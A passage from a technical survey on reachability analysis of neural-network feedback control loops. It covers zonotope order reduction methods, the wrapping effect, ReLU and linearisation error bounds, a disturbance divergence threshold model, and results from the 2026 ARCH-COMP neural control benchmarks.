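| 10 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.5 |

Suppose the safe region ends at 0.5 in each coordinate. With a disturbance bound of 0.01, the proof fails at step 6. Removing the disturbance delays the failure only to step 7, and doubling the bound moves it up to step 5. The true reachable set stays well inside the safe region in all three cases. An engineer would gain almost nothing by specifying a quieter environment or a better-shielded plant in response to the failed proof.

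Drawing the box only after every second step solves the problem. After two steps the set has turned by 90 degrees, so the part that comes from the starting square is upright again and fits its box exactly. The computed radius is then exact at even steps and stays below 0.163 at odd steps, for any horizon, and the list never exceeds six generators.

Absorption also works here, even with a reduction to two generators after every step. If the two longest generators form the basis, they rotate with the loop and absorb the small disturbance generators, and the computed radius never exceeds 0.173.

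### Choosing a reduction for the next step

These results suggest choosing a reduction by what the loop will do to the set next. RAZeR, the reduction method by Krsmanović and colleagues, does this for each generator separately. If M is the matrix of the next step, the wrapping cost of boxing a generator g is

‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term is the total half-width that g contributes after the next step if the program boxes it now, and the second is its contribution if the program leaves it alone. In the rotating example, a generator (0.1, 0) costs nothing to box. A diagonal generator (0.1, 0.1) costs 0.127, because the next step would turn it onto an axis, while its box would turn onto a corner.

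The corresponding cost of absorption is

‖ |M·G*|·|v| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁.

RAZeR absorbs every generator for which absorption has a lower penalty than boxing, then boxes as many of the remaining generators as the order limit requires. Both operations only enlarge the set, so the result is a valid enclosure even if M is a poor prediction.

Krsmanović and colleagues tested the method on eleven scenarios from ARCH-COMP's nonlinear benchmarks and earlier work on adaptive reachability. These are nonlinear plants without neural controllers, so the experiment does not test neural feedback loops. They ran each scenario at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, giving 44 runs per method. RAZeR completed all 44, Girard's method 43, Combastel's 39, PCA 18 and Scott's absorption 9, and the set exploded in the remaining runs.

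Absorption did so badly, despite its good result on the hexagon, because its accuracy depends on the angles between the basis generators. Suppose the basis generators are the nearly parallel vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the surplus generator is (0, 0.1). The surplus generator equals the second basis generator minus the first, so its coefficients are −1 and 1, and absorption doubles both basis generators. The range of the first coordinate grows from ±2 to ±4, although the surplus generator did not affect that coordinate. Many plants shear the set as the cart does, which gradually turns the generators toward similar directions. Krsmanović and colleagues observed that boxing removes the accumulated shear, after which absorption works well again.

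The experiment also shows that order reduction can account for much of a computed set's size. In the scenario LALO-W05, Girard's method gave a final size of 1.69 at order 3 and 0.0605 at order 20. The plant and its starting set were the same, so at least 96% of the larger figure was excess. The run took 38 seconds at order 3 and only 5 seconds longer at order 20. The order mattered less in the scenario BIO, where the size fell only from 0.0187 to 0.0171.

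RAZeR did at least as well as the best established method for each scenario and order in 82% of cases, though a user would not know in advance which method that was. It took about 10% longer on average. Its advantage over Girard's method alone varies widely. In the scenario ROES at order 3, the final size was 8.6 with RAZeR and 24.8 with Girard's method, while on BIO, GENE and LOVO the two methods differed by less than about 1% at every order. Most of the larger gains occurred at low orders, so raising the order may help as much if there is enough memory.

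RAZeR did worst on the ROBE and JET scenarios. At order 3 on JET, its final size was 0.159, nearly six times the 0.0276 reached with absorption. At the same order on ROBE, its final size was 0.0188, compared with 0.0025 for Combastel's method. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix. Even where RAZeR beat the established methods, using its one-step forecast did not always give the best result. On LALO-W05 at order 3, RAZeR reached 1.35, while a variant that ignored the next matrix and applied a fixed preference for absorption reached 0.32.

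Prediction quality could matter more with a neural controller, because the matrix that approximates the network may change abruptly when neurons switch. The results from these eleven scenarios are not enough to tell whether it does.

### Turning the axes before reducing

A box fits a set much better in some orientations than in others, so a program can also choose its coordinate axes before reducing the set. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies this idea to plants whose matrices are unknown. The program has only noisy measurements of past runs, and its enclosure must cover every linear model that fits them.

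It stores these models as a matrix zonotope, which has a centre matrix and γ generator matrices. Each step multiplies every generator of the current set by the centre matrix and by each generator matrix, so the list of generators becomes at least 1 + γ times as long. With ten generator matrices, the list is more than 160,000 times as long after five steps. The program therefore can't postpone reduction for long, whereas a known linear model adds only a fixed number of generators per step.

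The method multiplies the set by the transpose of an orthogonal matrix P, which rotates it without changing its size, then applies Girard's reduction and rotates the result back:

P · reduce(Pᵀ E).

In a five-state example, Girard's reduction in the original axes gave a volume of 1,438 after one step. With a suitable rotation, the volume was 5.88, smaller by a factor of 244. If the difference were spread evenly over the five dimensions, each width would be smaller by a factor of about 3.

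Finding a good rotation can take only milliseconds. In a second five-state example, two fast methods derived P from the main directions of the uncertainty in the model, in 5 and 13 milliseconds. A general optimiser took 113 seconds and achieved practically the same result. All three enclosures had between 7.33 and 7.36 times the volume of the set computed with the true matrices. Xie and Alanwar compared these volumes in three of the five dimensions, because the exact five-dimensional calculation at step 5 would have needed more than 9,000 gigabytes of memory. Some of the factor of 7 comes from not knowing the true matrices, and no reduction method could remove that part.

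A rotation does not guarantee a smaller enclosure. Xie and Alanwar prove that the PCA directions minimise an upper bound on the volume of the added box, but the volume of the whole set also depends on the generators that the program keeps. They describe the method as never harmful because the result always contains the original set. The hexagon shows that the enclosure can still grow slightly, which could make a proof fail. Rotation also helps little when the surplus extends about equally in all directions, because no rotation is then much better than the others.

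In both examples the plant was linear and did not change over time, so a single rotation worked for the whole horizon. For a plant that changes over time, the program would have to update P at every step. The two fast methods take only milliseconds, but Xie and Alanwar leave this extension to future work.

### Avoiding the wrapping effect in fixed linear loops

For a loop with a fixed matrix A, a program can use boxes at every step and still avoid the wrapping effect. The method by Le Guernic and colleagues starts from the observation that two different operations cause the trouble together. Minkowski sums lengthen the list, which makes reduction necessary, and linear maps then carry the reduction's error forward. The method therefore keeps the two operations apart by computing three sequences of sets:

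X(k) = A·X(k−1), starting from X(0) = X

V(k) = A·V(k−1), starting from V(0) = W

S(k) = S(k−1) ⊕ V(k−1), starting from S(0) = {0}

The reachable set is R(k) = X(k) ⊕ S(k).

X(k) is the starting set's contribution after k steps, V(k) is the effect of a disturbance after k further steps, and S(k) is the combined effect of all disturbances so far. The program applies A only to X(k) and V(k), whose lists stay the same length, and not to S(k), whose list grows.

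The program can therefore simplify S(k) without carrying any error forward. It adds the box around V(k−1) rather than V(k−1) itself, so S(k) remains a box that needs only one number per axis. The sum of the boxes around two sets is the smallest box around the sum of those sets, so the result is the smallest upright box around the true reachable set. In the rotating example, this gives the exact radius along each axis at every step. This calculation draws as many boxes as the earlier one but applies A before boxing instead of after.

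Boxing mostly saves memory here. For a system with 200 states and 100 steps, Le Guernic and colleagues needed 133 megabytes for the exact zonotope and 3.7 megabytes for the boxes. The computing times on a 2006 computer were nearly equal, at 136 and 131 seconds, because multiplying matrices takes most of the time in both versions.

A related method computes values of the set's support function instead of storing the set. For any direction ℓ, the support function gives the largest value of ℓᵀx over all states x in the set. In a fixed linear loop, its value for R(k) is exactly the sum of its values for the terms A^k X, W, A W and so on. To check the gap between two cars, a program needs only the value in the direction in which the gap shrinks. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions*, Girard and Le Guernic use these values to compute tight enclosures with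 flat sides.

### Loops whose matrix changes with the set

A neural feedback loop has a fixed matrix only if the plant is linear and no neuron switches within the set. Otherwise the matrix M_k and the set L_k of approximation errors change at every step. If D_k stands for L_k ⊕ W, three steps without any reduction give

E(3) = M₂M₁M₀ X ⊕ M₂M₁ D₀ ⊕ M₂ D₁ ⊕ D₂.

At step 2, the disturbances and errors contribute M₁D₀ ⊕ D₁. To reach step 3, the program has to multiply this entire sum by M₂, whereas in the fixed loop it only had to add one more term. If the program has replaced the sum with a box, M₂ multiplies that box and the wrapping effect returns. The program can avoid this only by keeping every generator, which makes the list of generators long again.

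Changing matrices are difficult to handle even when they are all known in advance. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) notes that efficient methods of arbitrary precision previously existed only for systems that do not change over time. It proposes a method for linear systems that do change, including a version that works with zonotopes.

In a neural loop, the program cannot compute the matrices M_k and L_k in advance because they depend on the current enclosure E(k). Unreachable states added by an earlier reduction therefore usually increase the relaxation's error as well, and exact sums in later steps cannot undo that increase.

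One workaround is to choose a fixed matrix A, bound the difference between A·x and the real loop over the whole safe region, and treat this difference as an additional disturbance. Le Guernic and colleagues mention that their input set can include linearisation errors of this kind. Suppose the rotating matrix matches a neural loop to within 0.02 per coordinate wherever both coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With a real disturbance of up to 0.01, the total is at most 0.03, and the wrapping-free recursion gives a radius below 0.36 for every horizon. The computed set therefore stays inside the region where the error bound holds, so the proof is valid.

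If the error can reach 0.04, the computed radius approaches 0.6 and the proof fails, even if errors of that size occur only near the edge of the region, where no run ever goes. A bound computed for the current set alone would usually be smaller, but it would grow as the set grows.

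## Bounding errors that grow with the set

The disturbance bound stays the same at every step, but the error set L in the one-step formula grows with the enclosure and enlarges the next enclosure. Because of this feedback, a slightly larger disturbance can make a computation diverge while the true reachable set barely changes.

The strength of the feedback depends on how the program combines states with control inputs, how it relaxes the network and how it approximates the plant.

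### Losing the link between state and control

Consider the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with a network that returns exactly u = −0.5x. If the state lies within r(k) of zero and the disturbance within w̄, the true radius follows

r(k+1) = 0.5·r(k) + w̄.

If a program keeps only the range of the control input, as in an earlier one-step example, its radius follows

r(k+1) = 1.5·r(k) + w̄.

With an initial radius of 0.1 and a disturbance radius of 0.01, the difference compounds as follows.

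| Step | Link kept | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.385 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.891 |

After five steps, the computed radius is about 40 times the true one. The disturbance causes little of this gap, since the computed radius would still reach 0.76 without it.

Without the link between x and u, a better controller makes the computed bound looser. In this plant, the true growth factor is 1 minus the controller's gain (for gains up to 1), but the computed factor is 1 plus the gain. The control input u = −x, which has a gain of 1, would cancel the deviation completely and leave only the latest disturbance, yet the computed radius doubles at every step.

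Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe the range-only method as treating the network as an adversary. They give an example in which the plant is stable even without control, and the controller only speeds up its return to zero:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The goal is to find a box around zero, with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, that no run can leave. On the upper face, where x₂ = ξ₂, the rate of change of x₂ must not be positive. The range-only method allows u to take the value that raises x₂ fastest, even on that face, so it finds no such box, although many exist.

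### Keeping the link

Everett and colleagues keep the link with affine bounds, which are linear functions plus a constant. For every measurement y in a given set, the bounds satisfy

Φy + β ≤ N(y) ≤ Ψy + α.

To bound the next state in a given direction, Everett and colleagues use each control input's upper bound if that input pushes the state forward in this direction, and its lower bound if it pushes the state backward. They substitute these bounds into the plant's equation and then maximise over the states.

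Suppose the bounds in the example are −0.5x − δ and −0.5x + δ. The next state is then at most 0.5x + δ + w̄, so the radius follows

r(k+1) = 0.5·r(k) + δ + w̄.

The feedback still halves the deviation, and only the gap between the bounds adds excess. If δ is 0.01, the relaxation has the same effect as doubling the disturbance bound.

Measurement noise changes the network's input and widens the set of measurements over which the affine bounds must hold, which usually loosens the bounds.

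Jafarpour and colleagues compare two methods that use boxes but keep the link between the plant and the network. The interconnection-based method bounds the network separately on each face of the box. On the upper face of the example, x₂ equals ξ₂, so the method includes the term −3ξ₂ with the correct sign. It still treats the effect of x₁ on the plant and its effect on the network as unrelated, and adds their absolute values to get 1 + 3 = 4. The interaction-based method adds the two coefficients first, 1 − 3 = −2, and then takes the absolute value, which is 2.

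| Method | Highest rate of x₂ on the upper face | Ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ for which no run leaves the box |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | none |
| Interconnection-based | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Interaction-based | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for linear plants, the interaction-based enclosure always lies inside the interconnection-based one. This can fail for nonlinear plants because the coefficients vary with the state. The method then has to use upper and lower bounds on each partial derivative over the current box, and the gap between these bounds widens as the box grows.

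Jafarpour and colleagues observed this in a test with a nonlinear bicycle model and a network with two layers of 100 neurons. The position started within 0.05 of its centre on each axis, and the analysis covered 1.5 seconds in steps of 0.125. The interaction-based method was more accurate at first, then deteriorated, which they attribute to the derivative limits. Intersecting the two enclosures at each step gave a better result than either method alone, as did a refinement that varies one coordinate at a time when it computes the derivative limits.

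Both methods are fast. For a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 states in total, the interconnection-based method took 2.4 seconds and the interaction-based method took 46 seconds. POLAR, which uses Taylor models, took 71 minutes on a version of the problem without disturbances. But over-approximation still builds up in the boxes. Jafarpour and colleagues verified three of the 2022 ARCH-COMP benchmarks but could not verify the others because of this build-up and the benchmarks' long horizons.

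Zonotopes can keep the link between the state and the control input by sharing factors. If the state is x = 0.1·a₁, the control input is u = −0.05·a₁, with the same factor a₁. Their sum is 0.05·a₁, which has the correct radius of 0.05. If the input had its own factor a₂, the sum would be 0.1·a₁ − 0.05·a₂, with a radius of 0.15.

Polynomial zonotopes make this distinction explicit. Kochdumper and colleagues call a factor dependent if it can scale several generators and independent if it scales only one. Dependent factors represent the relationship between the network's state and input, including its nonlinear parts, while independent factors represent approximation errors. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give each factor a permanent symbol, so the program can identify the same uncertainty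 elsewhere in the loop or at a later step. The program can also use the symbols to estimate which directions of the initial set contribute most to the error.

Shared factors preserve the link only while their generators remain. Order reduction by boxing replaces some generators with new ones that have independent factors, so the relationships encoded by the replaced generators are lost.

### The error of a single neuron

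Keeping the link does not make the network's bounds exact. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z lies in [l, u], where u is now the upper limit, not the control input. If l is at least zero, the neuron returns z, and if u is at most zero, it returns zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, either rule may apply, and the neuron is called uncertain.

The graph of an uncertain neuron is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). It bends upward, so the straight line between its two ends lies above it everywhere:

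upper line: u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope of this line is u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. A line with the same slope through (0, 0) lies below the graph:

lower line: u·z/(u − l).

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the same gap for every z:

gap = −l·u/(u − l).

The zonotope relaxation that Kochdumper and colleagues describe uses the line halfway between these two, with an error of up to half the gap in either direction.

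Let d = u − l be the width of the range and let θ be the fraction of it that lies above zero. Then u = θd and −l = (1 − θ)d, so the gap equals θ(1 − θ)d. This is largest at θ = 1/2, so the gap is at most a quarter of the range's width.

The gap is 0.5 for the range from −1 to 1 but only 0.095 for the equally wide range from −0.1 to 1.9, because the neuron returns z over most of the second range.

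A triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) fits the graph more closely, with half the area of the strip between the two parallel lines, but a zonotope can't represent it because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent a ReLU's graph exactly. It notes that relaxing every uncertain neuron to a triangle tends to make the reachable sets overly conservative, but its method does replace exact graphs with triangles to keep the set's complexity below a chosen limit.

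Kochdumper and colleagues also use a parabola that starts flat at (l, 0) and ends at (u, u):

g(z) = u·(z − l)²/(u − l)².

For the range from −1 to 1, the neuron's output is at most 0.25 below g(z) and never above it, so the gap is half that of the straight lines. For the range from −0.1 to 1.9, the gap is 0.43, more than four times that of the straight lines. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the parabola loses accuracy when one limit is much larger than the other, and suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. The parabola also lengthens the set's description, because squaring a sum of generators creates many new products of factors.

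### More neurons become uncertain

A larger set affects the relaxation by widening the input range of neurons that are already uncertain and by making other neurons uncertain.

Let a neuron's input range have centre m and radius ρ. The neuron becomes uncertain when ρ exceeds the size of m, and its gap is then

(ρ² − m²)/(2ρ).

With m = 0.5, the gap is zero up to ρ = 0.5. It is 0.375 at ρ = 1 and 0.94 at ρ = 2.

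Suppose a layer has 20 neurons whose input ranges all have the same radius, with centres evenly spaced from −0.95 to 0.95. As the set grows, the layer responds as follows.

| Input radius | Uncertain neurons | Sum of all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 1.075 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.275 |
| 1.6 | 20 | 13.9 |
| 3.2 | 20 | 31.0 |

Up to a radius of 0.8, doubling the radius almost quadruples the total error, so the error grows roughly with the square of the set's size. Each gap on its own grows more slowly for large ranges, but doubling the radius also doubles the number of neurons that contribute to the total. Once all 20 neurons are uncertain, no more can contribute, and doubling the radius only about doubles the total error.

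Each uncertain neuron also adds a generator for its error. In this layer the number rises from 2 to 20, so a larger set needs more memory and stronger order reduction. In a network with several layers, the errors from one layer widen the input ranges of the next, which can make more of its neurons uncertain.

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, have no sharp transition of this kind. Every neuron needs an approximation for any range that contains more than one point. The error is small for narrow ranges, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and the error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the range's width.

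Everett and colleagues name loose relaxations as the main difficulty with large initial sets. The disturbance causes the same problem at later steps. Even a small disturbance enlarges the set of states that the network may receive, so the program has to relax the network over a wider range.

### Linearising the plant

Taylor's theorem shows how the error of the plant's linear approximation depends on the size of the set. For a function f of one variable and a set with centre m, it gives

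f(x) = f(m) + f′(m)·(x − m) + ½·f″(ξ)·(x − m)²,

where ξ is some point between m and x. The program keeps the linear part and bounds the last term. If the set has radius r and the second derivative never exceeds 2c in size, the error is at most c·r². Halving the radius of the set cuts this error to a quarter.

The error from losing the link between state and control doesn't improve in this way, since it makes the example's growth factor three times too large for a set of any size. Jafarpour and colleagues describe the difference with convergence rates. Plain interval arithmetic, which bounds each operation separately, generally has rate 1, so its excess shrinks only in proportion to the width of the input. Methods that use derivatives have rate 2, so their excess shrinks with the square of the width. These rates apply to a single evaluation of a function. Over many steps, the wrapping effect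 can leave an excess proportional to the size of the initial set, even with the tightest possible box at each moment.

With several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, and the error in each coordinate is

½·δᵀH(ξ)δ,

where δ is the deviation from the centre. The program has to bound this expression over the whole set, and the order of its calculations affects the result. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, compare three ways of doing this. A small example shows how they differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·(1 + x₂), with both variables between −0.2 and 0.2. At the centre, the function and its first derivatives are zero, so the linearisation error is f itself.

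| Method | Computed range of the error | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Path-based Hessian | −0.016 to 0.056 | 0.072 |
| Expanded interval Hessian | −0.016 to 0.064 | 0.080 |
| Classic interval Hessian | −0.064 to 0.064 | 0.128 |

The classic method multiplies the ranges of δᵀ, H and δ. It treats the two copies of δ as independent, so its range for x₁² can include negative values. The expanded method first writes out the products, then restricts the squares to nonnegative values.

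The path-based method also limits where it evaluates the second derivatives. It moves from the centre to the state one coordinate at a time. In the example, x₂ is still zero while x₁ changes, so the second derivative with respect to x₁, 2(1 + x₂), is exactly 2 on this part of the path. Over the full box, it varies between 1.6 and 2.4. Fang and colleagues prove that the path-based bound is never looser than the other two if the set is symmetric about the point of linearisation.

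They tested the method on a satellite with 7 states and a quadrotor with 12, using sets with radii from 0.01 to 0.2. The satellite is only mildly nonlinear, and every guaranteed bound stayed close to the largest errors found by sampling. The differences were larger on the quadrotor. The path-based bound was the tightest throughout, and the interval Hessian became very loose at a radius of 0.2. A single curvature estimate for the whole operating region was loose for small sets because it does not depend on a set's size or location. The fixed-matrix workaround described earlier has the same disadvantage.

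The path-based bound took less than a millisecond to compute on a graphics processor, while CORA's interval Hessian took 12 seconds for the satellite and 227 seconds for the quadrotor. Most of this difference comes from the implementation, not the new formula, because Fang and colleagues' version of the classic method was even faster than the path-based bound.

Once the program has a range for the error, it treats the error as another disturbance. The range is often not centred on zero; the path-based range in the example has its centre at 0.02 and a radius of 0.036. A method that only accepts disturbances centred on zero would need a radius of 0.056 to cover the same range.

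Fang and colleagues used these bounds to plan trajectories and feedback controllers together with the reachable sets around them. Including the linearisation error enlarged the satellite's sets by only 4% on average. It enlarged the sets by 99% for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, where a neural network modelled the motion. The smaller sets computed without this error were not valid, because some simulated runs left them. Requiring disturbances centred on zero made the valid sets another 25% larger.

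These percentages do not apply directly to neural feedback loops, because Fang and colleagues' program chooses a controller that keeps the reachable sets small, while a verifier analyzes a network that is already fixed. Even with a fixed controller, the size of the computed sets depends on the method. For one of their planar quadrotor controllers, the enclosure computed by the interval tool immrax diverged after a few steps, while the sets from their own method remained bounded.

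### Polynomials of higher degree

A program can also keep the quadratic or higher terms of the Taylor expansion. This reduces the error for a small set, because the error of a degree-N polynomial scales with the set's size to the power N + 1, but it can increase the error for a large set.

Xie and Alanwar show this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. The function is smooth for all real numbers but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i. Its Taylor series around zero therefore converges only within a distance of 0.2, while the interval extends to a distance of 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and higher degrees widen it further.

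A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree approximates the function over the whole interval, not just near the centre, and gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Higher degrees tighten the enclosure further.

The same limit applies to the sigmoid functions that some controllers use to switch smoothly between two modes. A sigmoid with a lower temperature τ switches more sharply, and its Taylor expansion at the switching point works only up to a distance of πτ, which is about 0.31 for τ = 0.1. If the set grows beyond this distance, the computation can fail where the controller changes its behaviour. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, though wider sets require higher degrees. If the loop contains only polynomials, the program needs neither approximation.

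### A threshold for the disturbance

The combined effect of these errors is easiest to see in a model with a single radius:

r(k+1) = a·r(k) + c·r(k)² + w.

Here r(k) is the radius of the computed set, w is the disturbance radius, and a is the factor by which the program's linear calculation scales the set. The term c·r² represents errors that grow with the square of the set's radius. Linearisation errors grow this way, and so did the relaxation error in the layer of 20 neurons, up to a radius of 0.8. The model is only illustrative, because real enclosures have different sizes in different directions, and both a and c change from step to step.

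The radius stops changing when r = a·r + c·r² + w, or

c·r² − (1 − a)·r + w = 0.

This quadratic equation has the solutions

r = [(1 − a) ± √((1 − a)² − 4cw)]/(2c).

Let a be less than 1. If the expression under the root is zero or positive, a radius that starts from zero rises to the smaller solution and stays there. If it is negative, no radius satisfies the equation, and r(k) grows without limit. Bounded growth from zero therefore requires

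4cw ≤ (1 − a)².

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the largest permitted disturbance radius is 0.02. The model gives the following results.

| Disturbance radius | Final radius without the error term | Final radius with the error term | Largest initial radius that stays bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.341 |
| 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.019 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.245 |
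| 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.021 | 0.105 | none | none |

The error term enlarges the final radius by 17% at a disturbance radius of 0.01 and by 63% at 0.019. Raising the disturbance radius from 0.019 to 0.020 adds 0.045 to the final radius, compared with 0.005 in the linear calculation. At 0.021, the computed radius eventually diverges, whereas it would settle at 0.105 without the error term.

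The threshold is sensitive to a. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 halves 1 − a, so the permitted disturbance falls by three quarters, to 0.005. Halving c only doubles the permitted disturbance. If a is 1 or more, every positive disturbance causes divergence. Losing the link between state and control raises a, to 1.5 in the opening example. The wrapping effect also raises it, and in the rotating loop it increased the factor from 0.9 to 1.27. A better linearisation will not bound the radius in a program with either problem.

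Whether the divergence is real depends on details that the error bound leaves out. Compare the loops

x(k+1) = 0.8x + 0.5x·|x| + w(k) and x(k+1) = 0.8x − 0.5x·|x| + w(k).

Linearising at zero gives both loops the factor 0.8 and the error bound 0.5r², so the program computes the same sets for both. In the loop with the plus sign, the quadratic term pushes the state outward, and some runs diverge if the disturbance can reach 0.021. In the loop with the minus sign, it pulls the state back, and no run starting from zero goes beyond 0.086 under the same disturbance bound. The computed set diverges in both cases because the error bound includes only the size of the quadratic term, not its sign.

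### When divergence becomes visible

Above the threshold, the radius may grow slowly for a long time. Starting from zero with a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, it exceeds 1 at the following steps.

| Disturbance radius | First step with a radius above 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | 130 |
| 0.025 | 53 |
| 0.030 | 35 |
| 0.040 | 23 |
| 0.050 | 17 |

With a disturbance radius of 0.021, the set's radius stays between 0.15 and 0.25 for about 75 of the 130 steps, because in that range the linear part shrinks the set almost as much as the disturbance and the error enlarge it. At step 50 the set's radius is about 0.19, compared with about 0.15 for a disturbance radius of 0.019, which never leads to divergence. A proof over 50 steps with a safe limit of 0.5 would succeed in both cases, and the results would give little sign that the computation with the larger disturbance fails over a longer horizon.

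Once the quadratic term dominates, the growth is faster than exponential. With a disturbance radius of 0.025, the set's radius takes 45 steps to exceed 0.4 but only eight more to exceed 1. Raising the safe limit from 1 to 2 would allow only two more steps.

This model would eventually stop fitting a ReLU network, because once every neuron is uncertain, the relaxation error grows only in proportion to the set. If the control input is also the only source of nonlinearity, the computed radius grows at most exponentially from that point, though by then the computed set has usually left the safe region.

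### The effect of the initial set

The initial radius also has a threshold, the larger solution of the quadratic equation, which is 0.341 for a disturbance radius of 0.01. A set that starts with radius 0.34 slowly shrinks to 0.059, while one that starts at 0.35 exceeds 1 after about 25 steps. In a linear calculation with a = 0.8, both would shrink to 0.05.

The two thresholds depend on each other. The initial radius can be almost 0.4 without disturbance, but it can't exceed 0.245 with a disturbance radius of 0.019. A larger disturbance bound therefore allows less uncertainty about the starting state, even if the disturbance alone would cause no trouble. Splitting the initial set can help because each piece may start below the threshold even when the whole set starts above it.

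Xie and Alanwar measure such a limit for real computations. They define a method's certified wall as the largest initial half-width for which it reaches the end of the horizon and meets the specification there. In all their tests, whenever a method succeeded for one half-width, it also succeeded for every smaller one they tried, so they could locate the wall by bisection. Unlike the threshold in the model, the wall depends on the horizon, because a slowly diverging computation can still succeed if the horizon is short enough.

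## What the ARCH-COMP neural control benchmarks show

In the single-radius model, a slightly larger disturbance can make a computation diverge. ARCH-COMP's neural control category, where several research groups run their tools on the same problems every year, provides little evidence about this effect because its problems contain almost no disturbances. Only one of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 round has a continuous disturbance, and all three tools that report a result for it proved the requirement. Every failed proof in that round concerned a loop without any disturbance.

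### The 2026 round

CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part. All four ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory, so their computing times are comparable apart from differences between programming languages. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

| Benchmark | States | Horizon | Control steps | Uncertainty after the start |
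|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | none |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | none |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | up to 0.0001 in acceleration |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 10 s | 10 | pilot's choice of acceleration |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | none |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | none |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | none |
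| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | none |
| Docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | none |
| Navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | none |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | none |

None of the benchmarks includes measurement noise. In ten of them, the starting state is the only unknown. Even the front car in the cruise control problem brakes with a fixed command of −2, although a real driver might brake harder or more gently.

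Several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition, so a tool can return more than 12 verdicts.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs covers only a reduced starting set. One of immrax's two violations is doubtful, because the results table lists a violation for attitude control but the accompanying text reports a proof.

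The five unknown verdicts are CORA's on the double pendulum and Docking, JuliaReach's on Docking and the quadrotor, and CROWN-Reach's on CartPole. As shown earlier, CORA's enclosure caused the double pendulum failure.

### The Unicycle disturbance

The Unicycle benchmark models a car with two position coordinates x₁ and x₂, a heading x₃ and a speed x₄:

dx₁/dt = x₄ cos x₃, dx₂/dt = x₄ sin x₃, dx₃/dt = u₂, dx₄/dt = u₁ + w.

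A network with one layer of 500 neurons controls a car by setting the inputs u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The disturbance w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The car starts about 10.5 length units from the origin and has to reach a small set around it within 10 seconds. CORA took 8.0 seconds to prove that it does, CROWN-Reach took 10.5 and JuliaReach took 7.1.

By a rough calculation, the disturbance can have only a small effect. If the control inputs do not react to it, a constant disturbance of 0.0001 changes the speed by 0.0001 · 10 = 0.001 over the whole run, and the position by at most ½ · 0.0001 · 10² = 0.005.

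| Coordinate | Half-width of the starting set | Largest shift from the disturbance | Half-width of the goal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Heading | 0.005 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Speed | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

Relative to the goal set's half-width, the shift is largest in x₂, at 2.5%. Uncertainty about the starting speed matters much more, because an error of 0.005 would move the car by 0.05 over 10 seconds, ten times as far as the disturbance does.

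These figures are not bounds for the real loop, because the network reacts to every deviation and may reduce or amplify it. The goal set's half-width also overstates the room available, because in JuliaReach's simulations the car reaches the goal set only at the last moment, so even a small shift could matter. JuliaReach therefore evaluates its final set at exactly 10 seconds rather than over the whole last time interval, which gives a tighter result.

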